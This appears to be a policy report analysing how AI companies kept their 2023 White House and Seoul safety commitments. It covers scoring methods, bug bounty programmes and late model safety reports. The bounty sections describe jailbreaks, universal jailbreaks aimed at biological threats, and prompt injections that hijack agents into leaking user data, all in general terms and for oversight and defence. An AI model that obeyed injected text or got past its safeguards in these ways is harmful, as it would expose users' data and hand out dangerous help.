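The Brennan Center asked companies about the White House commitments in December 2024, but the review that followed, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), covers a different agreement, an accord on deceptive AI content in elections that 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024. Its ratings can't fill gaps in the White House record, but its method is a useful contrast. In the appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers say they accepted what companies wrote as truthful and did not check it against outside information. They rated a commitment "not met" where a company had submitted nothing, so a company's grade depended heavily on whether it responded and how fully.

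The replies to the Brennan Center are more informative about the White House commitments than the review is. The Brennan Center invited companies to go through the commitments by number, but Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon in January 2025, wrote a general account of red-teaming, industry partnerships and watermarks. Schrantz reported that Amazon had worked with others on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and for deception by models, which bears on the company's disputed zero. On security, the reply covers encryption of customers' data but not insider threats or the protection of model weights.

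Google did answer by number, in the same set of emails as Schrantz. Under information sharing, it cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, offering a new promise as evidence that it had kept an old one. Under weight security, it described its general security framework and a new industry coalition but mentioned no programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the world's largest technology companies were thus asked directly for evidence on this commitment and still left out one of the three measures it names. They may have had security reasons for keeping quiet, but the missing evidence can no longer be explained only by a lack of requests.

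As Donald Trump prepared to return to office, FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the US government, found that only a handful of companies would say publicly whether they were sticking to the commitments. Wang and colleagues published their paper in October 2025 but stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the change of president. Their scores therefore don't reflect any practices that companies have dropped or started since.

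## Did the more specific White House items score higher?

The specific items scored slightly higher. By the end of 2024, the 16 signatories had earned 56% of the points for promises with exact wording and 48% for open-ended ones. Among the specific promises, the companies earned 69% of the points for those whose results an outsider could check, but only 29% for those carried out inside the company, well below the figure for open-ended promises. These groups and percentages are a new calculation from the table of scores by Wang and colleagues, who did not sort their 30 questions by wording and might disagree with some of the placements.

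### Sorting the items

An item is one of the 30 yes-or-no questions. It is specific if it names an act, such as publishing test results, and open-ended if it gives only an aim, such as advancing privacy. A specific item is publicly checkable if meeting it normally produces something outsiders can see, such as a report, a membership or a watermark. The number after each item is how many of the 16 companies earned the point.

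| Specific, publicly checkable | Specific, not publicly checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Report capabilities: 16 | Red-team with outsiders: 8 | Work with peers on a standard for marking AI content: 15 |
| Join a forum on safety standards: 16 | Red-team internally: 7 | Advance safety research: 12 |
| Mark AI-made images: 15 | Keep model weights in a secure environment: 5 | Protect children: 11 |
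| Offer a tool to detect own content: 15 | Limit access to weights: 4 | Advance privacy: 10 |
| Report inappropriate uses: 15 | Red-team for all listed risks: 2 | Share information with companies: 9 |
| Mark AI-made audio: 14 | Detect insider threats: 2 | Support research on society's challenges: 9 |
| Report limitations: 12 | | Support education and training: 8 |
| Report appropriate uses: 12 | | Share information on risks through a forum: 7 |
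| Add AI to an existing bug bounty: 7 | | Share information with governments: 2 |
| Report on societal risks: 7 | | Empower trust and safety teams: 2 |
| Report safety evaluations: 5 | | Help citizens understand AI: 0 |
| Report results of adversarial tests: 5 | | |
| Start a new bounty, contest or prize: 4 | | |
| **143 of 208 (69%)** | **28 of 96 (29%)** | **85 of 176 (48%)** |

The classification of some items is debatable. For example, companies promised to support initiatives that train students and workers, and you could argue that this is specific because funding a single course would fulfill it. Reclassifying it would change each average by less than half a point, because its score of 8 is close to both. Reclassifying some other items would change the averages much more.

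Eight of the 19 specific items were each credited to 12 or more companies, and the other eleven to eight or fewer. Most of the open-ended items fell between these two groups. The median specific item was credited to seven companies and the median open-ended item to nine, so comparing medians instead of averages would suggest that the companies kept the open-ended promises better.

Eleven of the 16 companies did better on specific items than on open-ended ones, though the difference was under five percentage points for Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had the largest gap, with 95% of the specific points and 55% of the open-ended ones. Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Salesforce did better on the open-ended items, and Salesforce did much better, with 64% on those and 42% on the specific ones. All 16 scored higher on the specific items that outsiders can check than on the specific items they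 can't. This difference was small for OpenAI and Palantir, and Palantir's would be larger without the three points for weight security that it received by default.

### How firm is the eight-point gap?

The table shows what happens to the averages under different ways of counting.

| Change to the count | Specific, checkable | Specific, not checkable | All specific | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
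| None | 69% | 29% | 56% | 48% |
| Leave out points given by default | 64% | 27% | 52% | 46% |
| Leave out the four items on marking AI content | 62% | 29% | 50% | 44% |
| Treat the two bounty items as one | 73% | 29% | 58% | 48% |
| Move three loosely worded items to open-ended | 69% | 40% | 63% | 42% |
| Move six loosely worded items to open-ended | 64% | 40% | 58% | 50% |
| Frontier Model Forum members only | 86% | 56% | 76% | 71% |
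| The other ten companies only | 58% | 13% | 44% | 35% |

Companies got 36 points by default, 28 of them for specific items, mostly on watermarks. Leaving out these default points narrows the gap to about six points. Leaving out everything on marking AI content has a similar effect.

The bounty items instead narrow the gap, because Wang and colleagues scored two alternatives as separate items. Eight companies did at least one. If the two are combined into one item and each of those eight companies gets full marks for it, the gap widens to ten points.

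The gap changes most if three of the specific items are counted as open-ended. In these items, companies promised "significant attention" to the listed risks in their red-teaming, an "appropriately secure environment" for model weights, and a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats. A strict reader could say that these adjectives leave too much open for the promises to count as specific. The three items earned only nine of 48 points between them, so moving them raises the specific group's score, lowers the open-ended group's, and widens the gap from eight points to 21.

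That result makes exact wording look better than a consistent reading would, because it ignores the same adjectives in other items. "Robust" also describes the mechanisms that companies promised for marking sound and images, and "significant" also describes the limitations they promised to report. These three items scored 14, 15 and 12, and moving them as well brings the gap back to about eight points. Someone who already knew the scores could get almost any answer from modest to dramatic by choosing which adjectives to count.

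The specific items score higher in every row of the table, but this is weaker support than it might seem, because all the rows reuse the same scores. The usual significance tests would also make the gap look far more certain than it is, because they would treat the 480 answers as independent when a single fact about a company often settled several of them. For example, membership of the Frontier Model Forum accounts for 12 of the 16 points on sharing information with companies and on sharing it through a forum, and Google earned three points with its watermarking system, SynthID.

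The wording of the commitments also tends to vary with their subject. Only two of the eight, on information sharing and on marking AI content, contain both specific and open-ended items. The commitments on red-teaming, weight security, bounties and public reporting are specific throughout, and those on societal risks and society's greatest challenges are open-ended throughout. Comparing specific items with open-ended ones therefore mostly means comparing testing, security and disclosure with research and public-benefit projects. Companies might treat these subjects differently regardless of how the commitments were worded.

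The two commitments that mix specific and open-ended items allow a slightly fairer comparison, and their results differ. On marking AI content, the three specific items earned 92% of their points, while the open-ended one, a promise to work with peers only "as appropriate", earned 94%. On information sharing, all 16 companies kept the specific promise to join a forum, while the three open-ended items earned 38% of their points. But Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that members of that forum, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, exchange sensitive information on risks there. The drafters presumably wanted companies to share warnings, but companies could keep the specific promise without sharing any.

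### What outsiders can see

Scores differ much more by whether outsiders can see the result than by whether the wording is exact. Among specific items, the gap between those outsiders can check and those they can't is 40 points in the basic count and at least 24 in every row of the table. The gap between specific and open-ended items is never more than 21 points.

The open-ended items also differ in visibility. Four concern things that mostly happen out of sight: the three kinds of information sharing and the authority of trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products). The other seven concern activities that companies tend to publicise, such as research, partnerships and courses. A scorer can find evidence of these activities, but that doesn't settle whether a company has done enough to keep an open-ended promise.

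| | Mostly visible to outsiders | Mostly out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 143 of 208 (69%) | 28 of 96 (29%) |
| Open-ended | 65 of 112 (58%) | 20 of 64 (31%) |

Specific promises scored higher than open-ended ones only where outsiders can see the result, by 11 points. Where outsiders can't see it, open-ended promises scored two points higher, a difference too small to mean anything. Promises with visible results scored higher than those without by 40 points among specific promises and 27 among open-ended ones.

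Red-teaming arguably belongs among the checkable items, since the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. Moving all three red-teaming items there would leave the gap between the groups at 40 points. The checkable group would fall to about 63%, and the other group, which would then contain only weight security, would fall to 23%.

Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, even for private promises, which probably explains part of the gap. The gap therefore doesn't show that companies break promises when nobody is watching.

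A rough calculation shows that this rule could explain the whole gap. Suppose the companies kept their private promises 69% of the time, the same rate the scores suggest for the checkable ones. The score of 29% would then mean that about two in five of the companies that kept a private promise published good enough proof of it. That is quite plausible for security measures, which companies have reasons to keep quiet about. But the gap could also come from real neglect, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

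Seven of the 16 companies earned the point for internal red-teaming. Five of the other nine (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce) had said publicly that they tested their own models, and Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises. The scorers denied them the point because they could not tell whether the tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security, the areas the commitment names. If a general statement had been enough, 12 companies would have earned it. The scorers' rule is reasonable, since a test for rude language doesn't show that a model won't help someone build a weapon. But these five companies scored zero because they published too little detail, not because they were found to have done no testing.

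The problem is most extreme among the ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, which earned eight of 60 points on the private items. Three of these were Palantir's default points for weight security. Four went to Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI for external red-teaming, because they took part in the same public event. The eighth, Nvidia's point for internal red-teaming, was the only one earned through a programme that a company ran itself. Either most of these companies do very little testing and security work that meets the commitments, or they publish very little about it.

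### Lenient and strict readings of vague promises

The scores for open-ended items have a different weakness, because the scorers had to decide what the promises meant. For the vaguest clauses, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a "minimum viable standard" of public accountability. This seems fair to the companies, which could hardly have known what else to do, but it also means that an open-ended promise could earn a point with much less effort than a specific one.

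The promise to advance AI safety research is a good example. Cohere earned the point partly by allowing outsiders to stress-test its models, and OpenAI earned it for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks. A policy isn't normally considered research, though writing one may well require some. OpenAI has published plenty of safety research, so it would surely have earned the point anyway, but the justification shows how broadly the clause can be read. Even so, the scorers refused to count Adobe's work on bias and fairness as safety research.

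Other open-ended clauses were also scored strictly. A company earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams only if it explicitly named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Google passed because its team reviews products before launch, and Inflection passed because its safety team may block malicious users. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, Microsoft a responsible AI council and Cohere a Responsibility Council, but all three companies failed because none described a trust and safety team with real powers. The criteria were also demanding for the promises to share information with governments, which earned two points, and to help citizens understand AI, which earned none.

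Four of the open-ended items come from a single sentence, in which companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. All four are equally vague, but they scored 2, 12, 10 and 11 respectively. The last three together earned 33 of 48 points, or 69%, which is also the average for the specific, checkable items. Some of the loosest wording in the text therefore scored as well as the most exact, once the scorers had settled on a standard that companies could meet.

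Even after the standard was chosen, applying it was sometimes difficult. Under the promise to support research on society's greatest challenges, the criteria exclude projects driven by commercial gain. Amazon failed because it sells computing services to firms that develop drugs and save energy. Palantir passed because of a partnership with an energy company that uses Palantir's software in the shift to green energy. Perhaps Palantir's project had more public purpose than a normal sale, but the scorers didn't explain how in their short justification. They called Cohere's Aya, a project to make AI work in more languages, "highly commendable", but failed Cohere because they thought Aya was too unlike the examples in the text, such as cancer detection and climate change.

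The 48% is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues had to replace each vague promise with an exact test before they could score it. For protecting children, the test was mainly whether a company works with organisations such as Thorn against child abuse material, or designs its services to prevent such abuse. The score shows how many companies passed that test, which wasn't part of what they signed. It therefore can't show how companies respond to vague wording compared with exact wording.

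The researchers recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it. Their main argument is that companies and the public are very unlikely to read a vague commitment in the same way, and they doubt that commitments as general as the one on protecting children mean much at all. This argument does not depend on specific promises scoring higher. Their scores for the vague items are decent evidence for it, since those scores changed so much depending on how the items were interpreted.

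### Exact promises with very different scores

Even among specific promises that outsiders can check, the scores fall into two groups. Eight items earned 90% of their points: three on marking and detecting AI content, one on joining a forum, and four on reporting capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses. The other five, two on bounties and three on reporting safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial tests, earned 35%, not much more than the private items. All five involve looking for faults in the company's own product or telling the public about its risks.

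Public reporting allows the best comparison because the items to be reported appear in a single list in the White House text, with little difference in wording. Twelve companies earned the point for reporting limitations, seven for societal risks, and five each for safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. The company, document and readers are the same for all four items, so neither specific wording nor visibility explains the differences.

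The strict standard for safety evaluations explains part of this result. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published evaluations that fell short of it, and counting them would raise the score from five to ten. The standard for limitations was much lower, so even the specific items were not all scored equally strictly.

Reporting capabilities and reporting adversarial tests make a better pair, because both criteria closely follow the wording of the commitments. The first requires public documentation of what the model can do, and the second requires the results of attempts to make it misbehave. All 16 companies met the capabilities requirement, some with very little. Adobe got the point for a press release about its image generator, and Inflection for sample prompts and answers. Such material helps to sell a product. Adversarial test results are just as easy to publish, but they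 describe the product's failures, and only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI published them. How much keeping a promise could hurt a company probably matters here at least as much as the promise's wording.

Four of the eleven companies that did not earn the point came close. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they carried out adversarial testing but left out the results. They evidently had something to report and a document to put it in. They missed out because the White House text specifically calls for "the results of adversarial testing". If it had called only for an account of the testing, all four would probably have earned the point, and the count would have risen from five to nine with no change in what the companies did. Exact wording may well encourage companies to keep a promise, but it also makes a failure easier to prove, which can hide that benefit in the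 scores.

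## Did companies open bug bounties to flaws in their AI systems?

According to evidence collected by Wang and colleagues, half of the White House signatories had opened a bug bounty for AI or extended an existing one to cover it by the end of 2024. The promise states exactly what a company must do but doesn't define which flaws count. A company could therefore keep it by paying for reports of ordinary security bugs in its AI products, while paying nothing to someone who showed that its model would help build a weapon. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some evidence of dangerous model behaviour, but mostly through closed programmes limited to biological threats.

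### Security bugs and unsafe behaviour

The promise let companies either create a new bounty, contest or prize for reporting "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or add AI to an existing bug bounty. Only the first option mentions unsafe behaviour, and only as an example of a weakness. A company that chose the second could apply rules written for ordinary software and still keep the promise.

A security bug is a mistake in software or its setup that lets people do things they aren't allowed to do, such as read another customer's chats. Engineers can usually reproduce the bug, find its cause and fix it, and the industry has long experience deciding what such reports are worth.

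An AI model may behave unsafely even when its software works as its engineers built it, so there is often no faulty line of code to repair. For example, someone may find a way past the model's safeguards, called a jailbreak, and get help with weapons that the model should refuse to give. The same jailbreak may work once and fail the next time, and training the model to resist it may not stop similar ones. Unsafe responses also vary greatly in the harm they can do, from a rude joke to instructions for making a pathogen.

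Companies have good reasons to keep jailbreaks out of an ordinary bounty, which might otherwise attract many trivial reports with no clear fix. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, giving as examples those that only produce rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the researcher can point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This rule is sensible for a team that fixes bugs, but it could exclude a model's most worrying failures if nobody knows how to fix them.

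Some flaws, such as prompt injection, fall between ordinary security bugs and problems with a model's behavior. In a prompt injection, an outsider's text hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak its user's data or do something else harmful. Like ordinary hacking, this involves an attacker and a victim, but the weakness is in how the model responds to text.

### Who passed at the end of 2024

Four companies passed the first half of the promise and seven the second.

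| Company | New bounty, contest or prize | AI in existing bounty | What the scorers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Invite-only bounty for model safety, extended to jailbreaks that work across many questions |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | New AI bounty, and a Copilot bounty under existing terms |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Bounty for its systems, extended to "model issues" |
| Inflection | Yes | No | Closed pilot for invited security researchers, with no older bounty to extend |
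| Adobe | No | Yes | Existing bounty extended to its image generator and its origin labels for content |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Existing programme accepts reports on generative AI |
| Google | No | Yes | Existing programme rewards attacks specific to generative AI |
| Meta | No | Yes | Existing privacy and security bounty includes its language models |
| Apple | No | No | Existing bounty extended to its AI servers, but not to AI systems |
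| Cohere | No | No | Invite-only bounty with too little public detail |
| Palantir | No | No | Existing bounties do not mention AI |
| Salesforce | No | No | Existing bounty does not specify that it covers the company's AI |
| Scale AI | No | No | Prize pool for a benchmark, not for reporting weaknesses |
| IBM, Nvidia, Stability AI | No | No | No relevant evidence |

To meet the criteria for the first half, a company's bounty had to reward reports of "model vulnerabilities and safety issues", cover its flagship system, and come with enough public information for people to see what it did and how to take part. Of the four companies that passed, only Anthropic has an entry that plainly describes a safety bounty. Inflection's mentions only "vulnerabilities", and Microsoft's mentions only a new AI bounty.

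OpenAI's entry refers to model issues, but Zach Stein-Perlman had said the company's bounty excluded them. OpenAI's later actions fit his account better. When it launched its safety bounty in March 2026, it said the programme was for risks that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" and so fell outside its security bounty. The security bounty may have accepted some model issues, but OpenAI evidently thought it left a large gap.

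To pass the second half, a company only had to extend an existing bounty to AI systems, such as by adding parts of its flagship model or new types of vulnerability. Four companies passed only this half, and the criteria did not require them to pay for reports of unsafe behaviour. Meta's bounty covered privacy and security issues, so a report that Llama gave dangerous advice might well have earned no reward.

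Apple's failure shows that the term "AI systems" is also ambiguous. The company had extended its bounty to Private Cloud Compute, the servers it built to process AI requests privately, but Wang and colleagues decided that this did not include AI systems. You could argue that servers built to run AI are part of an AI system, in which case Apple did what the second half calls for. If the drafters instead wanted outsiders to examine the AI itself, then a bounty that covers only conventional bugs in a chatbot's website shouldn't count either.

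The scorers treated closed programmes unevenly. Cohere ran an invite-only bounty through the platform Bugcrowd but failed because it published too little about the programme. Inflection passed with a closed pilot, though its entry gives hardly any more detail. Anthropic received both points for a single 2024 announcement, which the scorers counted as both a new bounty and the extension of an old one.

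Scale AI's score of zero is easier to defend. The company had offered prizes connected with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions for AI models, but that contest doesn't encourage anyone to report a weakness responsibly.

IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI probably had no public bounty for AI at the time, since a company has little reason to hide one. They could still have had a private one, as Cohere did.

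### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for in 2026

The two companies' bounties first covered different kinds of flaws. OpenAI began with security bugs, and Infosecurity Magazine dates the programme's launch to April 2023, three months before the White House announcement. OpenAI initially offered between $200 and $20,000 per report. It added its first bounty for biological risks in July 2025.

Anthropic's first bounties covered the behaviour of its models. By 2024 it was paying invited researchers for finding safety problems in its released models, and it then offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet deployed. Its bounty for security bugs was private until 7 May 2026, when it opened to the public, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic closed an older disclosure programme and redirected reports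 to the public bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

Both companies have ended up with much the same division.

| Programme | Who can take part | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Anyone | Security bugs in its products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Anyone | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, abuse of accounts | $7,500 |
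| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, security | Anyone | Security bugs in its infrastructure and code | No maximum in the policy |
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks, mainly on biological threats | $35,000 |

A company can avoid most of the problems with an open jailbreak bounty by paying only for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions instead of just one. The company chooses a fixed set of dangerous questions so it can measure success, and it ignores one-off failures.

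Anthropic's public bounty policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The company invites people to report such problems by email, but the policy does not promise payment. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a second programme, which covers jailbreaks of the classifiers that guard its models. Accepted researchers get free access to a version of the latest model with its current safeguards and can submit findings at any time. Anthropic alone decides whether a model's answer reveals enough harmful detail to earn a payment.

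OpenAI's safety bounty pays for prompt injections that reliably hijack a user's agent, meaning that the attack must work at least half the time. The White House clause lacks this kind of detail. But several of the listed categories mainly protect OpenAI, such as outputs that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, or ways around its controls on automated use. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, researchers must report a severe problem that they can reproduce consistently and recommend clear steps to deal with it.

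Rewards for finding security flaws are far higher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised them again in November 2026. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical bug in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses.

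OpenAI does seem to consider jailbreaks important, however. Its 2025 bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 each offered $25,000 to the first person whose single jailbreak could get answers to ten biological and chemical safety questions. In July 2026 it made the biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026), which is more than anyone can earn for reporting an ordinary critical security bug. Anthropic has also more than doubled its top reward since 2024. The rewards may have risen because jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because the companies now worry more about what a successful one could do.

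Both companies still have no standing bounty for many kinds of "unsafe behaviors." Someone who found that a chatbot regularly encourages self-harm, for example, would have no clear claim to a reward. OpenAI might pay after considering the case, and it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, but a researcher couldn't count on either.

### Legal protection for researchers

Bug bounties are of limited use if researchers fear being sued. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found company policies on AI bounties and outside research unclear and uneven. It argued that these policies suppress the reporting of flaws, because researchers may fear legal reprisals even for responsible testing. Researchers lacked a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith.

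Wang and colleagues treat support for such research as something the commitment requires, but its wording calls for an incentive and never mentions legal protection. A company can offer one without the other. At the end of 2024, Cohere allowed deliberate stress-testing and adversarial attacks on its models, but had no bounty that the scorers would credit. Microsoft offered both, because its existing safe harbour policy covered its Copilot bounty.

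Anthropic's 2026 bounty policy also has a safe harbour. The company will not pursue legal action over research and disclosure that follow its rules, though it alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. This protects researchers who find bugs in Anthropic's code, but it gives much less assurance to those who test Claude's behaviour uninvited, because the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Researchers accepted into the model safety programme are in a better position because Anthropic authorises their testing.

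Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme give up most of their freedom to publish. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe any jailbreak without permission, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's public bounty gives researchers more freedom. The company supports their right to disclose the bugs they find once it has agreed to the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar bugs to other companies.

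Secrecy makes sense for a technique that could help someone make a biological weapon, but these agreements also stop researchers from publishing how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long the fixes took. Neither company promises in its programme rules to publish those figures itself. The agreements may even prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

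### How much the clause secured

The promise was specific enough to show that companies such as Nvidia and IBM had no public evidence of keeping it, but it required only a programme of some kind. If it had required payment for reports of unsafe behaviour, between one and four of the 16 companies would have passed at the end of 2024, depending on how generously you read the entries for Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI.

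It's also doubtful how much the promise influenced these programs. OpenAI's bounty predated it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* linked the company's 2025 jailbreak bounty to safeguards under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The promise may have had some influence on Google, which announced in 2023, the year it signed, that it was extending its bounty to generative AI.

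A stricter clause could still have allowed for the difficulties with jailbreaks. For example, companies could have promised to pay for reports of severe unsafe behaviour in their most capable released model, to list the harms that count, and to publish each year how many reports they rewarded. OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of the first two for biological threats. The annual count would take little work to produce, would not help attackers, and would show outsiders whether anyone is finding such behaviour.

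## Which new models did companies have to report on, and did they?

The White House signatories promised reports only on new, significant public releases that beat a certain benchmark, which changed between July and September 2023. The Seoul signatories promised to report on frontier AI, but not to publish a report for each release. Google reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI on Deep Research about three weeks after each launch, so both companies seem to have complied late. OpenAI planned no report on GPT-4.1, but the promise probably didn't cover that model. xAI seems to have taken longer to report on Grok 4, but it had signed only the looser Seoul commitments.

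### The two White House definitions of scope

The reporting promise covers "all new significant model public releases within scope". The White House never defined "significant", so companies can decide whether an upgrade or a new mode counts. It did define the scope, first in July 2023, when it limited promises about particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for image generation. In September it changed the comparison from the industry frontier to the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment".

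Qualifiers like these create loopholes, but there are also good reasons for them. People know least about the dangers of the newest and strongest models, and a full safety report on every minor model would be a lot of work for little benefit. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the explicit focus on frontier models a notable part of the July announcement.

This focus also left out many systems. Three days after the announcement, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments would not apply to systems only as capable as GPT-4. It thought they would probably miss narrow-purpose systems too, although the mention of DALL-E 2 suggests that the drafters wanted to compare at least image generators with one another. In August, Senator Mark Warner (2023) wrote to the companies and asked them to extend all the July commitments to their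 less capable models. He argued that these models can be the ones misused most often, partly because more people use them.

Whether a company has to report on a new model can depend on which definition applies. Suppose everyone agreed on a scale of overall ability, on which GPT-4 scored 40 and the best model now on the market scores 80. A smaller company, whose best model scores 60, releases one that scores 70. The company has to report on it under the September definition, because it beats the company's own best, but seems not to have to under the July definition, because a rival's model is still stronger.

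However, "current" in the July definition could refer to the day of signing or the day of release. If it refers to the day of signing, the bar stays at GPT-4's 40, and the smaller company has to report after all. If it refers to the day of release, the bar rises with each new record. The rising bar seems more plausible to me as a reading of "frontier", because a fixed bar would by now cover nearly every new model. But the list of named models fits a fixed bar quite well, so a critic could reasonably prefer that reading.

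The table adds two releases by the company that leads the market.

| Release | July, bar fixed at signing | July, bar at release | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller company, own best 60, releases a 70 | Report due | No report due | Report due |
| Market leader, own best 80, releases a cheaper 75 | Report due | No report due | No report due |
| Market leader, with a 90 it has not released, releases an 85 | Report due | Report due | No report due |

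The market leader's 85 falls outside the September definition because of the word "produced". The July text compares a new model with models that companies have released, but the September text compares it with the best model the company has "produced". Read literally, the September text doesn't require a company that keeps a stronger model in-house to report on the weaker one it sells, even if that is the strongest model anyone can buy, a result the drafters can hardly have intended.

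No single scale measures how powerful a model is overall. Companies compare models on many benchmarks, and a model may do better than another on coding but worse on science, so a company has some room to decide whether a new model is "overall more powerful". The September definition is easier to apply in this respect, since a company usually knows which of its own models is best. It's unclear whether the first seven signatories, including Google and OpenAI, ever had to follow it, because the White House did not say that it replaced the old definition for them.

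The scores for public reporting don't settle which models companies had to report on, or whether they did. Wang and colleagues quote both definitions, but some of the flagship models they scored, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, were never the strongest in the industry. If the July threshold rises with the frontier, Microsoft didn't have to report on Phi-4.

The clause also has no deadline, since companies promise only to publish reports "for" their releases. But a company can't take as long as it likes, because the purpose stated in the same paragraph is for users to understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. A report published after millions of people have started using a model has partly failed to serve that purpose.

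### What Seoul added and left out

The Seoul definition of frontier AI requires slightly less capability than the July one. It covers models that can "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model that only equals the best on the market qualifies under the Seoul text but not the July one. The model must also be general-purpose, which excludes a pure image generator.

The duties themselves are much looser. The opening promise to "publicly report" on capabilities and limitations doesn't require a report on each release. In Commitment VII, companies also promise to be transparent about how they manage risks, with exceptions for dangerous information and commercial secrets.

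These exceptions seem narrower than Computer Weekly suggested when it took them to mean that companies need not provide any information where they apply. They hold only "insofar as" publishing would do harm, so a company with one dangerous test result could withhold that result but would still have to publish the rest. They also belong to commitment VII, not to the opening promise to report capabilities and limitations, so they are a poor reason to publish nothing.

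### The disputed releases

The table lists the main disputed cases, along with two OpenAI releases that had a report on the first day.

| Release | Outside users got access | First report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Report to come when access widened |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | None needed |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | "Experimental" release |
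| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | Late August 2025 or after | None reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | None needed |
| Google, updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | None of its own at launch | Earlier evaluations applied |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google could not plausibly have argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to count. At launch, Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, concluded that it was almost certainly covered by the White House commitments. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks, so it would also have met the September definition.

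Google instead said it had not published a report because the release was experimental. On 2 April it told *Fortune* that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google releases "experimental" models in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes a model card at the production launch. She added that the company had already run its safety tests. But days earlier, as TIME reported, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

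That makes the explanation hard to accept. Neither set of commitments exempts experimental models, and the White House clause depends on whether a release is public, whatever the company calls it. Labeling a model experimental also doesn't protect users from dangerous advice it gives them. The explanation would have been reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, which isn't really a public release.

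The word "preview" has the same problem. Google began to use it on 16 April, the day it published the card. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, describes the preview as essentially the same model. A preview also needn't delay a report. Less than a month before Google's launch, OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" with a system card.

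The first card was short, at six pages by *Fortune*'s count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager" and noted that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming for bioweapon instructions. He said Google might not have finished its tests when it released the model, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

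If Google had finished the tests, as it said, it was late only in publishing the results. Otherwise, it would also have broken a separate and more important Seoul promise, to assess the model's risks properly before deployment. Outsiders could not tell which was true from what was published at the time, which is a good argument for publishing on the day of release.

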